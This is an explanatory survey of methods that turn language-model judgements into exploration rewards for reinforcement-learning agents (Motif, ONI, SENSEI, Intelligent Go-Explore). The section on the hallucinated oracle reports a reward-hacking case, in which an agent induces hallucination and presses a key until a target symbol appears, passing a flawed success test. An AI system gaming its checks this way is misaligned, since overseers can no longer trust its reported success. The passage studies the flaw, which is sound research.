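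To test how much the guidance in the prompt mattered, Klissarov and colleagues removed it, leaving the model to infer what good play means from the game's name. Agents trained on the resulting intrinsic reward still scored well, but considerably lower than with the one sentence of guidance. They also tested how much good play in the data mattered by discarding the better episodes. Performance dropped only slightly when the reward model learned from episodes with at most 700 points, but it collapsed when the limit was 400. These cuts also shrank the dataset from 500,000 pairs to around 100,000 and then to a few tens of thousands, so the collapse may be due to having too few pairs rather than to weak play.

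Motif also outperformed earlier methods in the staircase tasks. Some novelty-seeking methods helped agents reach the fourth-level staircase, but only when combined with the task's own reward. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiments on the third- and fourth-level staircases, agents given only the task's reward failed completely. On the oracle task, no earlier method had made meaningful progress without expert demonstrations, while agents given Motif's combined reward succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

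Larger versions of Llama 2 gave better rewards, and success on the third-level staircase task rose as the model grew from 7 billion parameters to 13 and 70 billion. But Zheng and colleagues found that the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of the newer Llama 3.1 produced similar results on the score and oracle tasks. This is probably because judging early-game messages takes a certain amount of knowledge, which small models now have. Some older models lacked it. When Klissarov and colleagues asked FLAN-T5 XXL about NetHack, it described a first-person shooter.

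### Why reward an opening door?

The messages with the highest reward include "The door opens," "You find a hidden door," and "With great effort you move the boulder." These events matter only because of what usually follows them. Mila's *Motif*, a plain-language summary from the Quebec AI institute, compares this to the common sense that leads people to expect that a key they find will open a door and that a door will have something new behind it.

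Such rewards help with both exploration and credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Exploration is hard because an agent that acts at random may seldom open a door and then walk through it. To see the credit assignment problem, suppose that a staircase lies forty steps beyond a closed door. An agent rewarded only for reaching the staircase must first get there by luck, then learn over many episodes that opening the door helped. A novelty reward comes sooner, when the agent sees the unfamiliar room behind the door, but the learning algorithm must still trace that reward back to opening the door, whereas Motif rewards the agent when the door opens.

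Klissarov and colleagues compare this reward to a value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a state. An agent with an accurate value function could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a value function is always specific to a policy. An open door is promising for a player who will walk through it, and the language model's preferences implicitly apply to such a player. The endless loops over armour and weapons arose because these agents didn't play that way. They couldn't wield a sword, for example, so picking one up was less valuable to them than to a player who could.

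Some of the highest-ranked messages are harder to justify, such as "It's a wall." and one about a monster biting the player. Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages, although length has nothing to do with progress in the game. The episode count limits the effect of these rankings, since these messages soon earn almost nothing when repeated.

### Steering an agent through the prompt

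The reward comes from a prompt in ordinary language, so a person can change what the agent pursues by changing a sentence in the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three variants of the prompt and compared the agent trained with each variant to one trained with the prompt without guidance. The table shows averages over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Agent | What the prompt favours | Measure | Change | Interval |
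|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gold Collector | as much gold as possible | gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| The Descender | going down the dungeon | dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| The Monster Slayer | combat | monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

The ranking of messages changed in ways that mostly make sense. For the Gold Collector, messages about finding a few gold pieces and about doors rose, the latter presumably because there may be gold behind doors. For the Descender, messages about doors and regained sight rose, but so did one announcing a full moon, which players can't cause. The prompts also prohibited some behaviors, such as fighting and descending in the Gold Collector's case. The percentages don't show whether the agents obeyed these prohibitions, because each measures only the behavior the prompt encouraged.

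The Monster Slayer prompt asked for combat and made no exception for pets. Under this prompt, the reward for the game's question "Really attack the little dog?" increased, although attacks on the pet had been among the least preferred events under the default prompt. A person would probably have interpreted the instruction less literally.

A follow-up, *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model's feedback to design a separate reward for each skill that a person describes in words, so that one agent can reuse and combine the skills.

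### The hallucinated oracle

Agents achieved a 30 per cent success rate on the oracle task, but the researchers saw that the successful agents almost never left the first level of the dungeon, where there is no Oracle.

The environment tests for success by checking whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent. The agent learned to make that symbol appear by hallucinating. It stays on the first level, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it finds a yellow mold, one of several hundred kinds of monster. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen. During the hallucination, the game displays each monster as a random monster or character from anywhere in the game. The agent stays next to a monster, which it would normally attack, until the monster's symbol changes to the Oracle's. The test then succeeds, and the environment gives the reward.

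D'Oro's post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, which describes the discovery, calls this wireheading because the agent interferes with its own perception instead of changing the world. A reader objected that the odds seemed too poor. With about 385 kinds of monster, the agent would need around 137 turns beside a hostile creature to have a 30 per cent chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would hardly survive that long. One of the paper's two lead authors looked again and found that pressing the Enter key changes the hallucinated appearances without letting any game time pass. The agent can therefore stand next to a monster and press Enter until the Oracle appears, without the monster getting a turn to attack.

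Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises their sum. Agents with only the task's reward lacked the skills to survive long enough to find the Oracle, real or hallucinated, so they never received the reward and learned nothing. Agents with only Motif's reward had the skills, but they received no reward from the Oracle's symbol and had no reason to spare a monster within reach. Agents with both rewards had the skills and the incentive, and the task's reward had a hundred times the weight of Motif's.

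This trick makes other results on the same task harder to interpret. Agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 "found" the Oracle much more consistently than those trained with smaller versions. But under the default prompt, agents mostly did this by hallucinating the Oracle, so the difference isn't evidence that they were better at the intended task. Zheng and colleagues knew of the problem and kept the task for completeness, since it still tests whether an agent can find a rare reward.

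### The flaw in the success test

The immediate fault is in the environment's test, which treats a symbol on the screen as proof that the agent has reached the Oracle. The researchers checked this with a version of the task called oracle-sober, in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained with the combined reward still solved this version, but less often. With the intrinsic reward alone, Motif did only slightly better than the other methods.

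The name "misalignment by composition" may make the task's reward seem better than it was. That reward was exploitable from the start, and it looked harmless only because an agent trained on it alone was too incompetent to exploit it. D'Oro concedes this in the post by counting incompetent behaviour as one of the two "aligned" behaviours. Any other source of skill, such as imitation of expert players, might have exposed the same flaw. The experiment shows that a reward isn't necessarily safe just because weak agents do no harm with it, and that adding a well-behaved second reward may give an agent the ability to exploit the first.

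Llama 2 had compared its message pairs before this agent existed and was never asked whether the agent had reached the Oracle, so the agent did not deceive it. A proxy observer that only scores single messages doesn't protect against such a trick, but this case doesn't show how easily an agent could mislead a model that judged the whole outcome.

But Motif's reward contributed more than general competence. Two of the messages near the top of its ranking are questions about whether to eat a corpse on the floor, and killing monsters also ranks high. Under the default prompt, the intrinsic reward therefore rewarded steps similar to those that begin the trick, which may have made the yellow mold's corpse easier to discover. The researchers did not test this link.

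### Two wordings, two strategies

The clearest evidence that the proxy observer shaped the outcome came from rewording its prompt. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version with nearly the same meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked which one shows improvement instead of which makes progress, and invited the model to comment on its uncertainty. They did not change the guidance about score, monsters, gold and stairs. The combined agent learned to make its character hallucinate under the default wording, but under the new wording it learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as intended.

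The environment's flawed test was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the language model's labels or from chance in training. A small change in wording altered some preferences, which changed the reward, and billions of steps of optimisation on the new reward led to a different strategy. On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference, whether the agents trained on both rewards or on the intrinsic one alone. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the score task is robust because many kinds of behaviour earn points, while the oracle task defines success very narrowly.

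These two prompts show that a person can't predict the trained behaviour from the prompt, because most readers would take both wordings as the same request. Inspecting the labels would probably not have helped much either. A preference between eating a dead monster and opening a door looks harmless in a single comparison, and neither kind of label involves the Oracle. Two prompts are too few to tell how often a rewording would lead to reward hacking.

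## Labelling an agent's own experience while it trains: ONI

In Motif, the language model labels messages once, before training begins, and all of them come from earlier agents. The new agent may go on to reach situations that those agents seldom met. The reward model still outputs a number there, although few labels or none support it. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, express this problem mathematically. They write the shortfall of an agent guided by a language model, compared with the best possible agent, as a sum of terms, one of which is

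$$c\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\,h(s')-\tilde V^{*}(s')\,\big]$$

Here h(s′) is the language model's estimate of how promising a state is, Ṽ*(s′) is the state's value under optimal play, c is a non-negative constant, and D^π is the set of states that the current policy π visits. The shortfall grows if h overestimates the states the agent visits now, even if it was accurate on the states that earlier agents visited. A fixed estimate can therefore become stale as the policy changes.

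In ONI, short for "Online Intrinsic Rewards", Zheng and colleagues have the language model label messages from the agent's own play while the agent trains, so ONI does not need the earlier dataset.

### The training loop

ONI repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The current policy plays 480 copies of NetHack in parallel.
2. ONI looks up each game message in a table of labels. If the message has no label yet, it goes to the top of a waiting list.
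3. On a separate machine, a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) takes messages from the top of the list, so the newest go first, and returns their labels.
4. ONI adds these labels to the table. Two of its three variants also use the labels to train a small reward model.
5. ONI computes the intrinsic reward from the labels it has so far, adds the extrinsic reward and updates the policy.

The game never waits for the language model, so training remains fast. The system plays about 32,000 steps per second without ONI, 30,000 with labelling, and 26,000 when it also trains a reward model to classify messages. In a run of two billion steps, which takes 19 to 20 hours, the language model labels about 810,000 messages on one graphics processor, or one for every 2,500 steps. The whole run takes far less time than the estimated 360 hours for Motif's labels, but most of the difference probably comes from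 ONI's smaller language model.

Labels also arrive with a delay, and because ONI sends the newest messages first, an older one can wait a long time. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for simplicity, and suggest that a better system might send the messages for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. Early in training there are too few labels to train a reward model reliably, so ONI starts training it continuously only after receiving 25,000, which takes a little over half an hour at the average rate, or 3 per cent of the run.

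### From labels to rewards

The retrieval variant asks the language model whether a message is helpful for making progress and stores the answer, 1 or 0, in a table H. For an observation o_t with message c_t, the intrinsic reward is

$$r_t^{i}=\begin{cases}H(c_t) & \text{if } c_t \text{ is in the table}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that finds a hidden passage earns no reward if the language model has not yet labelled the game's message about it. Once the table holds a 1 for that message, later discoveries that produce it earn a reward. Every new wording needs its own label, even if only the name of the monster differs.

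The classification variant uses the same labels to train a network that estimates the probability P_φ that a message is helpful:

$$r_t^{i}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P_\phi(\text{helpful}\mid o_t)>\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the threshold η is 0.5, an unlabelled message can earn a reward if it resembles helpful ones. But neither retrieval nor classification distinguishes good events from excellent ones, so finding a few gold pieces earns the same reward as finding hundreds.

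The ranking variant can make that distinction. It draws random pairs from the messages the agent has seen, has the language model pick the better one in each pair, and trains a reward model on these preferences as Motif does. Because ONI's data keep changing, it standardises these rewards with a running mean and standard deviation instead of Motif's fixed ones. All three variants use Motif's per-episode count to shrink repeated rewards.

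### Results in NetHack

Zheng and colleagues trained five agents per method on each of four tasks. The classification variant matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks. It did worse than Motif on the oracle task but much better than agents trained on the task's reward alone. The paper plots learning curves and doesn't list final scores. ONI needed neither Motif's prior dataset nor the extra play to collect it.

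The gap on the oracle task is hard to interpret because an agent can pass the test by hallucinating. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms never found this trick and that Motif's researchers attributed its discovery to Motif's more powerful exploration. A lower success rate may therefore mean weaker exploration or less cheating. The score task is also flawed, because a higher score doesn't always mean that a player is closer to winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses a measure of progress derived from human games for this reason.

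The researchers also trained agents without the extrinsic reward and measured gold, experience level, dungeon level and the number of places explored. The classification variant beat Motif on three of these four measures. In the preprint's version of this experiment, the ranking variant gained the most experience levels, while the classification variant led on the other measures. The form of the label may therefore affect what an agent pursues, even when the language model and its guidance stay the same.

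On the four tasks, the classification variant did slightly but consistently better than retrieval, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks take place so early in the game. Agents meet only a small fraction of the game's messages, and many helpful ones recur word for word, so a simple table works well.

When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the labels in a test on the oracle task, the retrieval variant performed much worse, but the classification variant did about as well as before because it could generalise from the remaining labels. Running the language model on four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but did not improve the agents.

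The choice of messages mattered more. When the ranking variant kept only one copy of each message, its list stopped growing at about 70,000 entries and the agent failed to learn. The agent probably failed because common messages then appeared in too few comparisons. For example, NetHack shows a blank message very often, so an inaccurate reward for it affects many steps. With duplicates removed, the blank message was no more likely to enter a comparison than a message the agent had seen once.

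### When labels collected in advance fail

Motif and ONI performed about equally well, so stale labels can't have done much harm in these tasks. But Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found a case, also in NetHack, where labelling in advance failed outright. They wanted to replace Motif's episode count, which is hard to compute in many environments. They showed the language model pairs of sequences instead of single observations, and told it to avoid repetitive sequences.

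This worked about as well as the count, but only when the language model labelled sequences during training. Performance collapsed when preferences were collected in advance, which the researchers attribute to frequent changes in the policy. Each new policy may repeat itself in ways that don't appear in older agents' data. Rewards based on single observations did equally badly, because one observation can't reveal repetition.

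### Actions, scores, preferences or code

ONI and Motif use a language model only to judge, but a language model could also choose the actions or write a program that computes the reward. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared these uses in four settings: NetHack; Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word; MetaWorld, where the agent controls a simulated robot arm; and MiniWob-Hard, a set of five difficult tasks on web pages.

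In one approach, GPT-4o chose every action itself. In the others, a separate agent learned from rewards supplied by a language model, with no reward from the environment. The researchers used Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, for images. They obtained rewards in four ways:

- a score from 0 to 5 for an observation;
- preferences between pairs of observations, from which they trained a reward model;
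- a program that computes the reward;
- the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal, as in ELLM.

Preferences were the only source of reward that worked in all four settings. Scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and similarity did worst overall. GPT-4o matched the preference-trained agents on the web tasks, where actions are close to ordinary language. It did poorly in the other settings, even though it was the more capable model and had worked examples and a chance to criticise its own plans.

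Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues suspected that language models don't understand how actions change these environments. They asked a model to predict the next observation, and it was right 65 per cent of the time in MiniWob-Hard, 28 per cent in Wordle and never in NetHack. They think factors other than poor prediction also contributed to GPT-4o's failure in Wordle. Judging progress requires less understanding of actions, because a model can recognise that holding a key is useful without knowing which movements lead to it. In a small grid world, the preference reward was high when the agent picked up a key and when it opened the locked door. The agent learned to reach the goal in a fraction of the steps needed by one rewarded only at the end.

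GPT-4o received no training on the tasks, while the other agents did, so the comparison may seem unfair. In the conference version of the paper, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) therefore also trained a language model to act, with a similar amount of computation and experience. Learning from preference rewards was still much more efficient. Showing the acting model those rewards in its prompt made no significant difference.

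*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains why scores work less well than preferences. A language model may reliably detect success, but its direct output often lacks the nuance to rate one state against the full range of alternatives. ONI's results complicate this explanation, since its yes-or-no labels did as well as preferences in NetHack. The difference might come from ONI's prompt, which reserves the positive label for extremely helpful messages. Less helpful ones earn no reward, whereas a score from 0 to 5 can reward an agent a little for almost anything. Neither paper tests this idea.

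Reward code works only when the program has suitable variables to read, and free text such as NetHack's messages is hard to process this way. Even in MetaWorld, it needed considerable help:

| Source of the reward | Input | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | images | none | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | images | expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | robot's sensor readings | none | 0% |
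| Code by Llama 3 70B | robot's sensor readings | background knowledge | 10% |
| Code by GPT-4o | robot's sensor readings | none | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | robot's sensor readings | background knowledge | 76% |
| Preferences from PaliGemma | images | none | 72% |

Some systems improve the code by testing it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), an agent trains briefly on the generated reward, automatic checks look for signs of failure, and the language model revises the code up to three times. Human feedback can help too. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), all ten attempts at training a racing agent met the requirements when people gave feedback on the results, but only three of ten did without it. The other seven probably failed because their agents collided or stayed off the track too long.

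### Errors that fresh labels repeat

Online labelling lets the language model judge situations that no earlier agent reached, but it doesn't improve the model's judgement. ONI's default prompt has the same priorities as Motif's. For yes-or-no labels, the prompt adds four examples. In one, the message "You hear someone counting money." is labelled extremely helpful, although the agent has only heard a sound and hasn't gained any money. If the language model generalises from this example, it may overrate similar hints wherever the agent goes.

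For yes-or-no labels, ONI never queries the language model about the same message twice, so a wrong answer stays in the table for the rest of the run. Zheng and colleagues believe this is why the classifier's estimates end up close to 0 or 1. An estimate of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean the language model would give the same answer 99 times out of 100.

In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), collecting new episodes in the environment didn't make a language model's labels useful. A Motif-style reward model trained on the language model's preferences over this data predicted its preferences on held-out pairs with 50.2 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. The paper argues that Motif depends on signs of progress that a model can recognise without knowing the task, such as lost health or gained resources. The language model had no such signs here, and in one example it made up a navigation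 task.

In such cases, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help, but giving the model information about the task can. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the language model's preferences agreed little with good play. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the agreement. In a MetaWorld task where agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences had a success rate of only 15 per cent, the researchers trained PaliGemma to describe about 100 images from the task, using captions written by GPT-4o. Agents trained on its new preferences did significantly better.

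## Finding interesting states from images and text: SENSEI and Intelligent Go-Explore

Motif and ONI depend on the messages that NetHack prints, but a robot at a desk has only camera images. If it seeks only novelty, it may spend its time moving its arm through empty space or hitting the desk at various speeds, while a person would try the objects and the drawer. *SENSEI* gets this human preference from a vision-language model, which compares images before the agent's main exploration begins. The paper's lay summary calls the model an "artificial caregiver" because *SENSEI* is inspired by children who learn by watching and imitating others. Intelligent Go-Explore instead queries a foundation model throughout the search. Both systems use the model to judge states, the situations an agent gets into, whereas a curriculum method uses it to choose tasks to practise.

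### From pairs of images to a reward

SENSEI starts by collecting pictures to compare, using Plan2Explore, a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations whose consequences it can't yet predict. This first agent explores for 500,000 steps in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack, and for a million steps in Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet.

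GPT-4 then compares these images in pairs and labels which is more interesting, with the options to choose both or to mark the pair as unclear. The researchers used 100,000 pairs for each MiniHack task and 200,000 for Robodesk. A small image network, trained on these labels with Motif's preference loss, outputs the semantic reward r^sem. In example episodes, this reward jumps just before the agent picks up a key and again when it reaches the locked door or chest with the key.

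The prompts contain a good deal of human guidance. The Robodesk prompt for GPT-4 describes holding an object, pushing something, opening the drawer or stacking blocks as interesting, and stretching the arm without touching anything as not interesting. The MiniHack prompt emphasizes finding items and exploring new rooms, and includes a text description of whether the agent has the key.

The researchers also had to edit the images. GPT-4 sometimes refused to label pictures of the default MiniHack character, perhaps because its horned helmet looked demonic, so they drew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. GPT-4 also mistook entrance staircases for exits, so they replaced the entrance staircases with plain floor.

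In Robodesk, the arm often hides the objects, so the researchers had GPT-4 label each pair twice, once from a right-hand camera and once from a left-hand one. They kept only the 139,409 pairs (69.7 per cent) where the two labels agreed. The disagreement doesn't measure the effect of the camera alone, because a different version of GPT-4 labelled each view. The researchers had already selected the pairs using hand-written rules, to make sure they contrasted interesting with uninteresting behaviour. They believe a larger random sample would make this step unnecessary, but the Robodesk results rely on it.

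### Interest first, then uncertainty

The second agent, which does the main exploration, learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action. SENSEI uses an existing design called DreamerV3, which compresses the current image and a memory of earlier ones into a latent state, a compact list of numbers. SENSEI adds an output, written r̂^sem, that predicts the semantic reward from the latent state. The policy can then practise on imagined sequences of states, and the world model estimates how interesting each state is. Drawing each imagined state and passing the picture to the reward model would be slower, and the reward model might score blurred pictures wrongly because it was trained only on real ones.

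Motif shrinks a reward each time the same message recurs in an episode. SENSEI has no messages to count, so it adds a bonus for uncertainty. Eight networks each predict the next latent state, and the bonus is their disagreement:

$$r_t^{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\operatorname{Var}_n\big(\hat z_{j,t}^{\,n}\big)$$

Here ẑ is network n's prediction for the j-th of J numbers in the latent state, and Var is the variance across the eight networks. This variance is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. With enough examples of a random event, such as television static, the networks should all converge on the same average prediction, so the event would no longer attract the agent.

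The agent maximises a combination of the two rewards whose weights depend on how interesting the current state is:

$$r_t^{\text{expl}}=a_t\,\hat r_t^{\text{sem}}+b_t\,r_t^{\text{dis}}$$

The weight a_t on interest and the weight b_t on uncertainty take one pair of values when the predicted semantic reward reaches a threshold Q_k, and another pair when it is below Q_k. The threshold is a moving estimate of that reward's k-th quantile, so with k = 0.75, a quarter of states count as interesting.

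| Environment | k | Weights below the threshold (interest, uncertainty) | Weights above it (interest, uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodesk | 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |
| MiniHack, key and door | 0.90 | 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 1 |
| MiniHack, key and chest | 0.90 | 1, 0.05 | 0.25, 1 |

The agent mostly seeks interest until a state's interest passes a threshold, and then it mostly seeks uncertainty. Suppose the threshold in Robodesk is 0.6 (all numbers here are invented). When the robot's arm is stretched into empty space, interest is 0.2 and uncertainty is 0.5, and the robot receives a reward of 0.2. When its gripper is at the drawer handle, interest is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.5, and the reward is 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58. Once the robot has learned what the drawer does and uncertainty has fallen to 0.1, the same position earns only 0.18, so the robot has a reason to try something else.

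An odd side effect of the rule is that a state with interest 0.59 would earn 0.59 however familiar it was. But if the agent stayed in such states, they would eventually make up the top quarter of its experience, and the threshold would drop until they counted as interesting too.

In Robodesk, the researchers also tried six pairs of fixed weights, and none did better than the switching rule. When the weight on interest was large, the robot interacted mostly with the drawer, the buttons and one block. The switching rule was less sensitive to its settings, and with each of four configurations, the agent interacted with objects at least as much as Plan2Explore did.

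### Keys and chests

The researchers tested SENSEI on two MiniHack tasks, with ten training runs per method. In one, the agent must find a key in a room of 15 by 15 cells, unlock a door and reach a staircase. In the other, it must find a key in one room and use it to open a chest in another. The agent sees only the cells within two steps of it. During 500,000 steps of exploration without any task reward, SENSEI picked up keys, opened locked doors and reached the chest with the key more often than Plan2Explore did. It also completed both tasks more often, although nothing told it what they were. (The paper shows these counts as bar charts without listing them.)

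Agents that maximised the semantic reward alone got stuck. In the chest task, they often took the key to the chest and stayed there without opening it. Standing at the chest with a key is an interesting state, and opening the chest ends the episode, so these agents had no incentive to open it. This can happen even if GPT-4's preferences contain no mistakes, because a reward for being in a promising state can lead an agent to stay there rather than take the next step. The uncertainty bonus corrects this by making the untried action attractive.

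The researchers then trained agents on the tasks' own rewards, starting from the world models learned during exploration. Agents with SENSEI's world model learned both tasks faster than agents with Plan2Explore's, DreamerV3 starting from scratch, and PPO, a standard method without a world model. Plan2Explore's world model didn't consistently beat starting from scratch, so the gain came from what SENSEI had explored rather than from exploration in general.

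On the door task, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and the paper reports an advantage of roughly two orders of magnitude for SENSEI. That figure must leave out most of SENSEI's preparation, because collecting the images and exploring took 500,000 steps each. With those million steps included, PPO's 20 million is at most twenty times SENSEI's total. An agent that faces several tasks in the same world could reuse the preparation for each.

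SENSEI can also supplement a task's own reward. Sancaktar (2025), one of the system's two lead developers, reports that in the video game Pokémon Red, SENSEI won the first gym badge, an early milestone, within two million steps, but Plan2Explore and DreamerV3 with the task reward alone did not.

### A robot at a desk

In Robodesk, the researchers counted how often objects moved during a million steps of exploration, with three runs per method. Robots trained with SENSEI interacted with most objects more often than robots trained with Plan2Explore or random network distillation. The Plan2Explore robots mostly stretched their arms, while those trained with random network distillation mostly moved their arms around the centre of the desk, where they hit the buttons.

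Counting completed tasks gives a less clear result, because a robot can complete some of them by accident. With Plan2Explore, the robot often opened the sliding cabinet fully just by stretching its arm against it. Objects a robot pushed off the table sometimes landed in the bin, which the camera barely showed.

The prompt lists the same interactions that the experiment counts, which could bias the result. The researchers therefore removed the list and had GPT-4 write its own description of the scene from a single picture, including what would be worth exploring. GPT-4 identified the arm as the agent and suggested grasping, pressing buttons and stacking, among other things. With this description, the robot interacted with the objects about as often as before, and still more than with either rival method. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can judge what is worth exploring without a human description,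 at least on a desk whose objects have obvious uses.

### What a perfect labeller would change

To measure the effect of GPT-4's labelling errors, the researchers replaced it with an oracle, a program that labels pairs of Robodesk states by fixed rules. The oracle treats a state as interesting if an object is moving, the drawer is open, the gripper is very close to a block or a handle, or the blocks form a stack. They then trained a reward model on these labels as usual.

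The robot interacted with objects more when SENSEI used the oracle's labels than when it used GPT-4's, though SENSEI with GPT-4's labels still beat Plan2Explore on average. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's signal is much noisier and harder for the agent to optimise, and that SENSEI should improve as vision-language models do.

Noise in GPT-4's judgement is probably only part of the explanation. The oracle's rules closely match the interactions that the experiment counts, so they reflect what the experimenters wanted to see, and GPT-4 could disagree with them without being wrong about what people find interesting. The oracle also has information that GPT-4 lacks, because a still image doesn't show whether a block is sliding or at rest. A more capable model would have the same problem with the same image. The researchers suggest labelling videos instead.

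Some of the noise also depends on the object. When GPT-4 labelled pairs from the right-hand camera only, the robot interacted less with the drawer, which is clearer from the left-hand camera, and more with the ball and the blocks, which usually start on the right. More labels from the same camera wouldn't average out this kind of error. However, the choice of cameras may not explain the whole difference, because the one-camera version kept all 200,000 pairs and the two-camera version lost 30 per cent of them.

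Even accurate labels can't make up for a narrow set of images, because a labeller can only rank what an earlier agent happened to do, and the reward partly reinforces that agent's habits. With images from Plan2Explore, the robot trained on the oracle's labels concentrated on the sliding cabinet and the upright block, the two objects that a stretching arm tends to hit. When the images came instead from an agent that had explored with direct access to every object's position and had produced more complex interactions, the robot focused more on the ball, the flat block and the drawer.

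### An archive of places to return to

SENSEI's rule of first reaching an interesting state and then exploring from it follows Go-Explore, an earlier algorithm that reached superhuman scores in Atari games where rewards are very rare. Go-Explore keeps an archive of states it has visited. It repeatedly picks one, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new states to the archive. This addresses two common failures of exploration, in which an agent forgets how to get back to a promising state or starts exploring before it has returned there.

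Go-Explore needs hand-written rules to run the archive. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a state counted as new if the agent had reached a new location or held more keys. Such rules are hard to write for a world that presents itself in sentences or unfamiliar pictures. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, therefore hand three decisions to a foundation model:

1. Which state to return to. The model sees a numbered list of the archived states and picks the most promising.
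2. What to do next. The model chooses a short series of actions from that state, with a list of the actions already tried there.
3. Which discoveries to keep. The model decides whether each new state is "interestingly new" compared with the archive, meaning that it is relevant to the task or could lead to further discoveries. In large environments, the program first saves every state and then has the model remove the dull ones.

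Intelligent Go-Explore returns to an archived state by restoring the simulator to it, which isn't possible with a physical robot. Lu and colleagues suggest training a policy to find the way back, or showing the model a record of the earlier route.

Intelligent Go-Explore guides a search and doesn't train a policy. It produces a sequence of actions that solves one particular problem, and the foundation model's parameters don't change. The original Go-Explore used the sequences it found as examples to train a policy that could handle random variation. Lu and colleagues leave that step to future work.

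### Results in puzzles and text games

Lu and colleagues compared their method with random actions and with three ways of using GPT-4 as an agent. The plain agent prompts the model for one action at a time. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before each action, and Reflexion adds lessons from the previous attempt. All methods had the same number of steps.

The first test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can make (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations, and on average it reached full success 70.8 per cent faster than depth-first search, an exhaustive method that follows each sequence of moves to its end. Plain GPT-4 solved 70 per cent, ReAct 82 and Reflexion 83. With Llama-3 400B, Intelligent Go-Explore solved 98 per cent and the best rival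 68. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, it solved 86 per cent, which wasn't significantly more than Reflexion's 80.

The other tests were BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "unlock the red door", and TextWorld, a set of text adventures. The table shows what percentage of 25 runs succeeded.

| Task | Random actions | Plain GPT-4 | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI in text: open a door | 2 | 36 | 64 | 64 |
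| BabyAI in text: put one object next to another | 6 | 12 | 48 | 84 |
| BabyAI in images: open a door | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| BabyAI in images: put one object next to another | 6 | 8 | 8 | 52 |
| TextWorld: Treasure Hunter | 0 | 64 | 84 | 96 |
| TextWorld: The Cooking Game | 0 | 40 | 56 | 92 |
| TextWorld: Coin Collector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

Intelligent Go-Explore had 250 steps for each BabyAI task. An earlier language model, trained with reinforcement learning for 1.5 million steps, had a success rate of only 4 per cent on the text version of the task of putting objects together. In Coin Collector, where the player searches a maze of rooms for a coin, Intelligent Go-Explore kept choosing rooms with unexplored exits, dropped rooms that had none left, and nearly always found the shortest route. It did worst at opening doors when working from images.

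### Which decisions matter

Restoring earlier states is itself an advantage, so Lu and colleagues tested what the model's judgement adds by replacing each of its decisions with a simple rule.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI: put next to | The Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of action | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
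| Every state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| No list of tried actions | 33% | 72% | 72% |

Without the model's judgement, the archive achieved almost nothing in the two harder environments. But the largest losses came from choosing actions at random, which doesn't test the model's judgement of whether a state is interesting. The two decisions about states made a smaller difference, and each result in BabyAI and TextWorld comes from only 25 runs, so the margins of error reach 20 percentage points. In the Game of 24, a simple list of actions already tried made more difference than all three of the model's decisions together.

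Every task here also has a stated goal, so the model can call a state promising because it is a step towards that goal. Lu and colleagues hope their method will recognise valuable discoveries that nobody anticipated, but success rates on set tasks don't show whether it does. SENSEI's exploration without a task comes closer to testing whether a model can recognise states that are interesting apart from any goal.

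### Judging in advance and judging as the search goes on

SENSEI collects GPT-4's judgements before the main exploration begins. Labelling all 200,000 Robodesk pairs from both cameras cost about 1,200 dollars, at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per label. The reward model and the world model then score every state without querying GPT-4 again, though the whole system is slower than Plan2Explore, running at 7.5 steps per second rather than 10.

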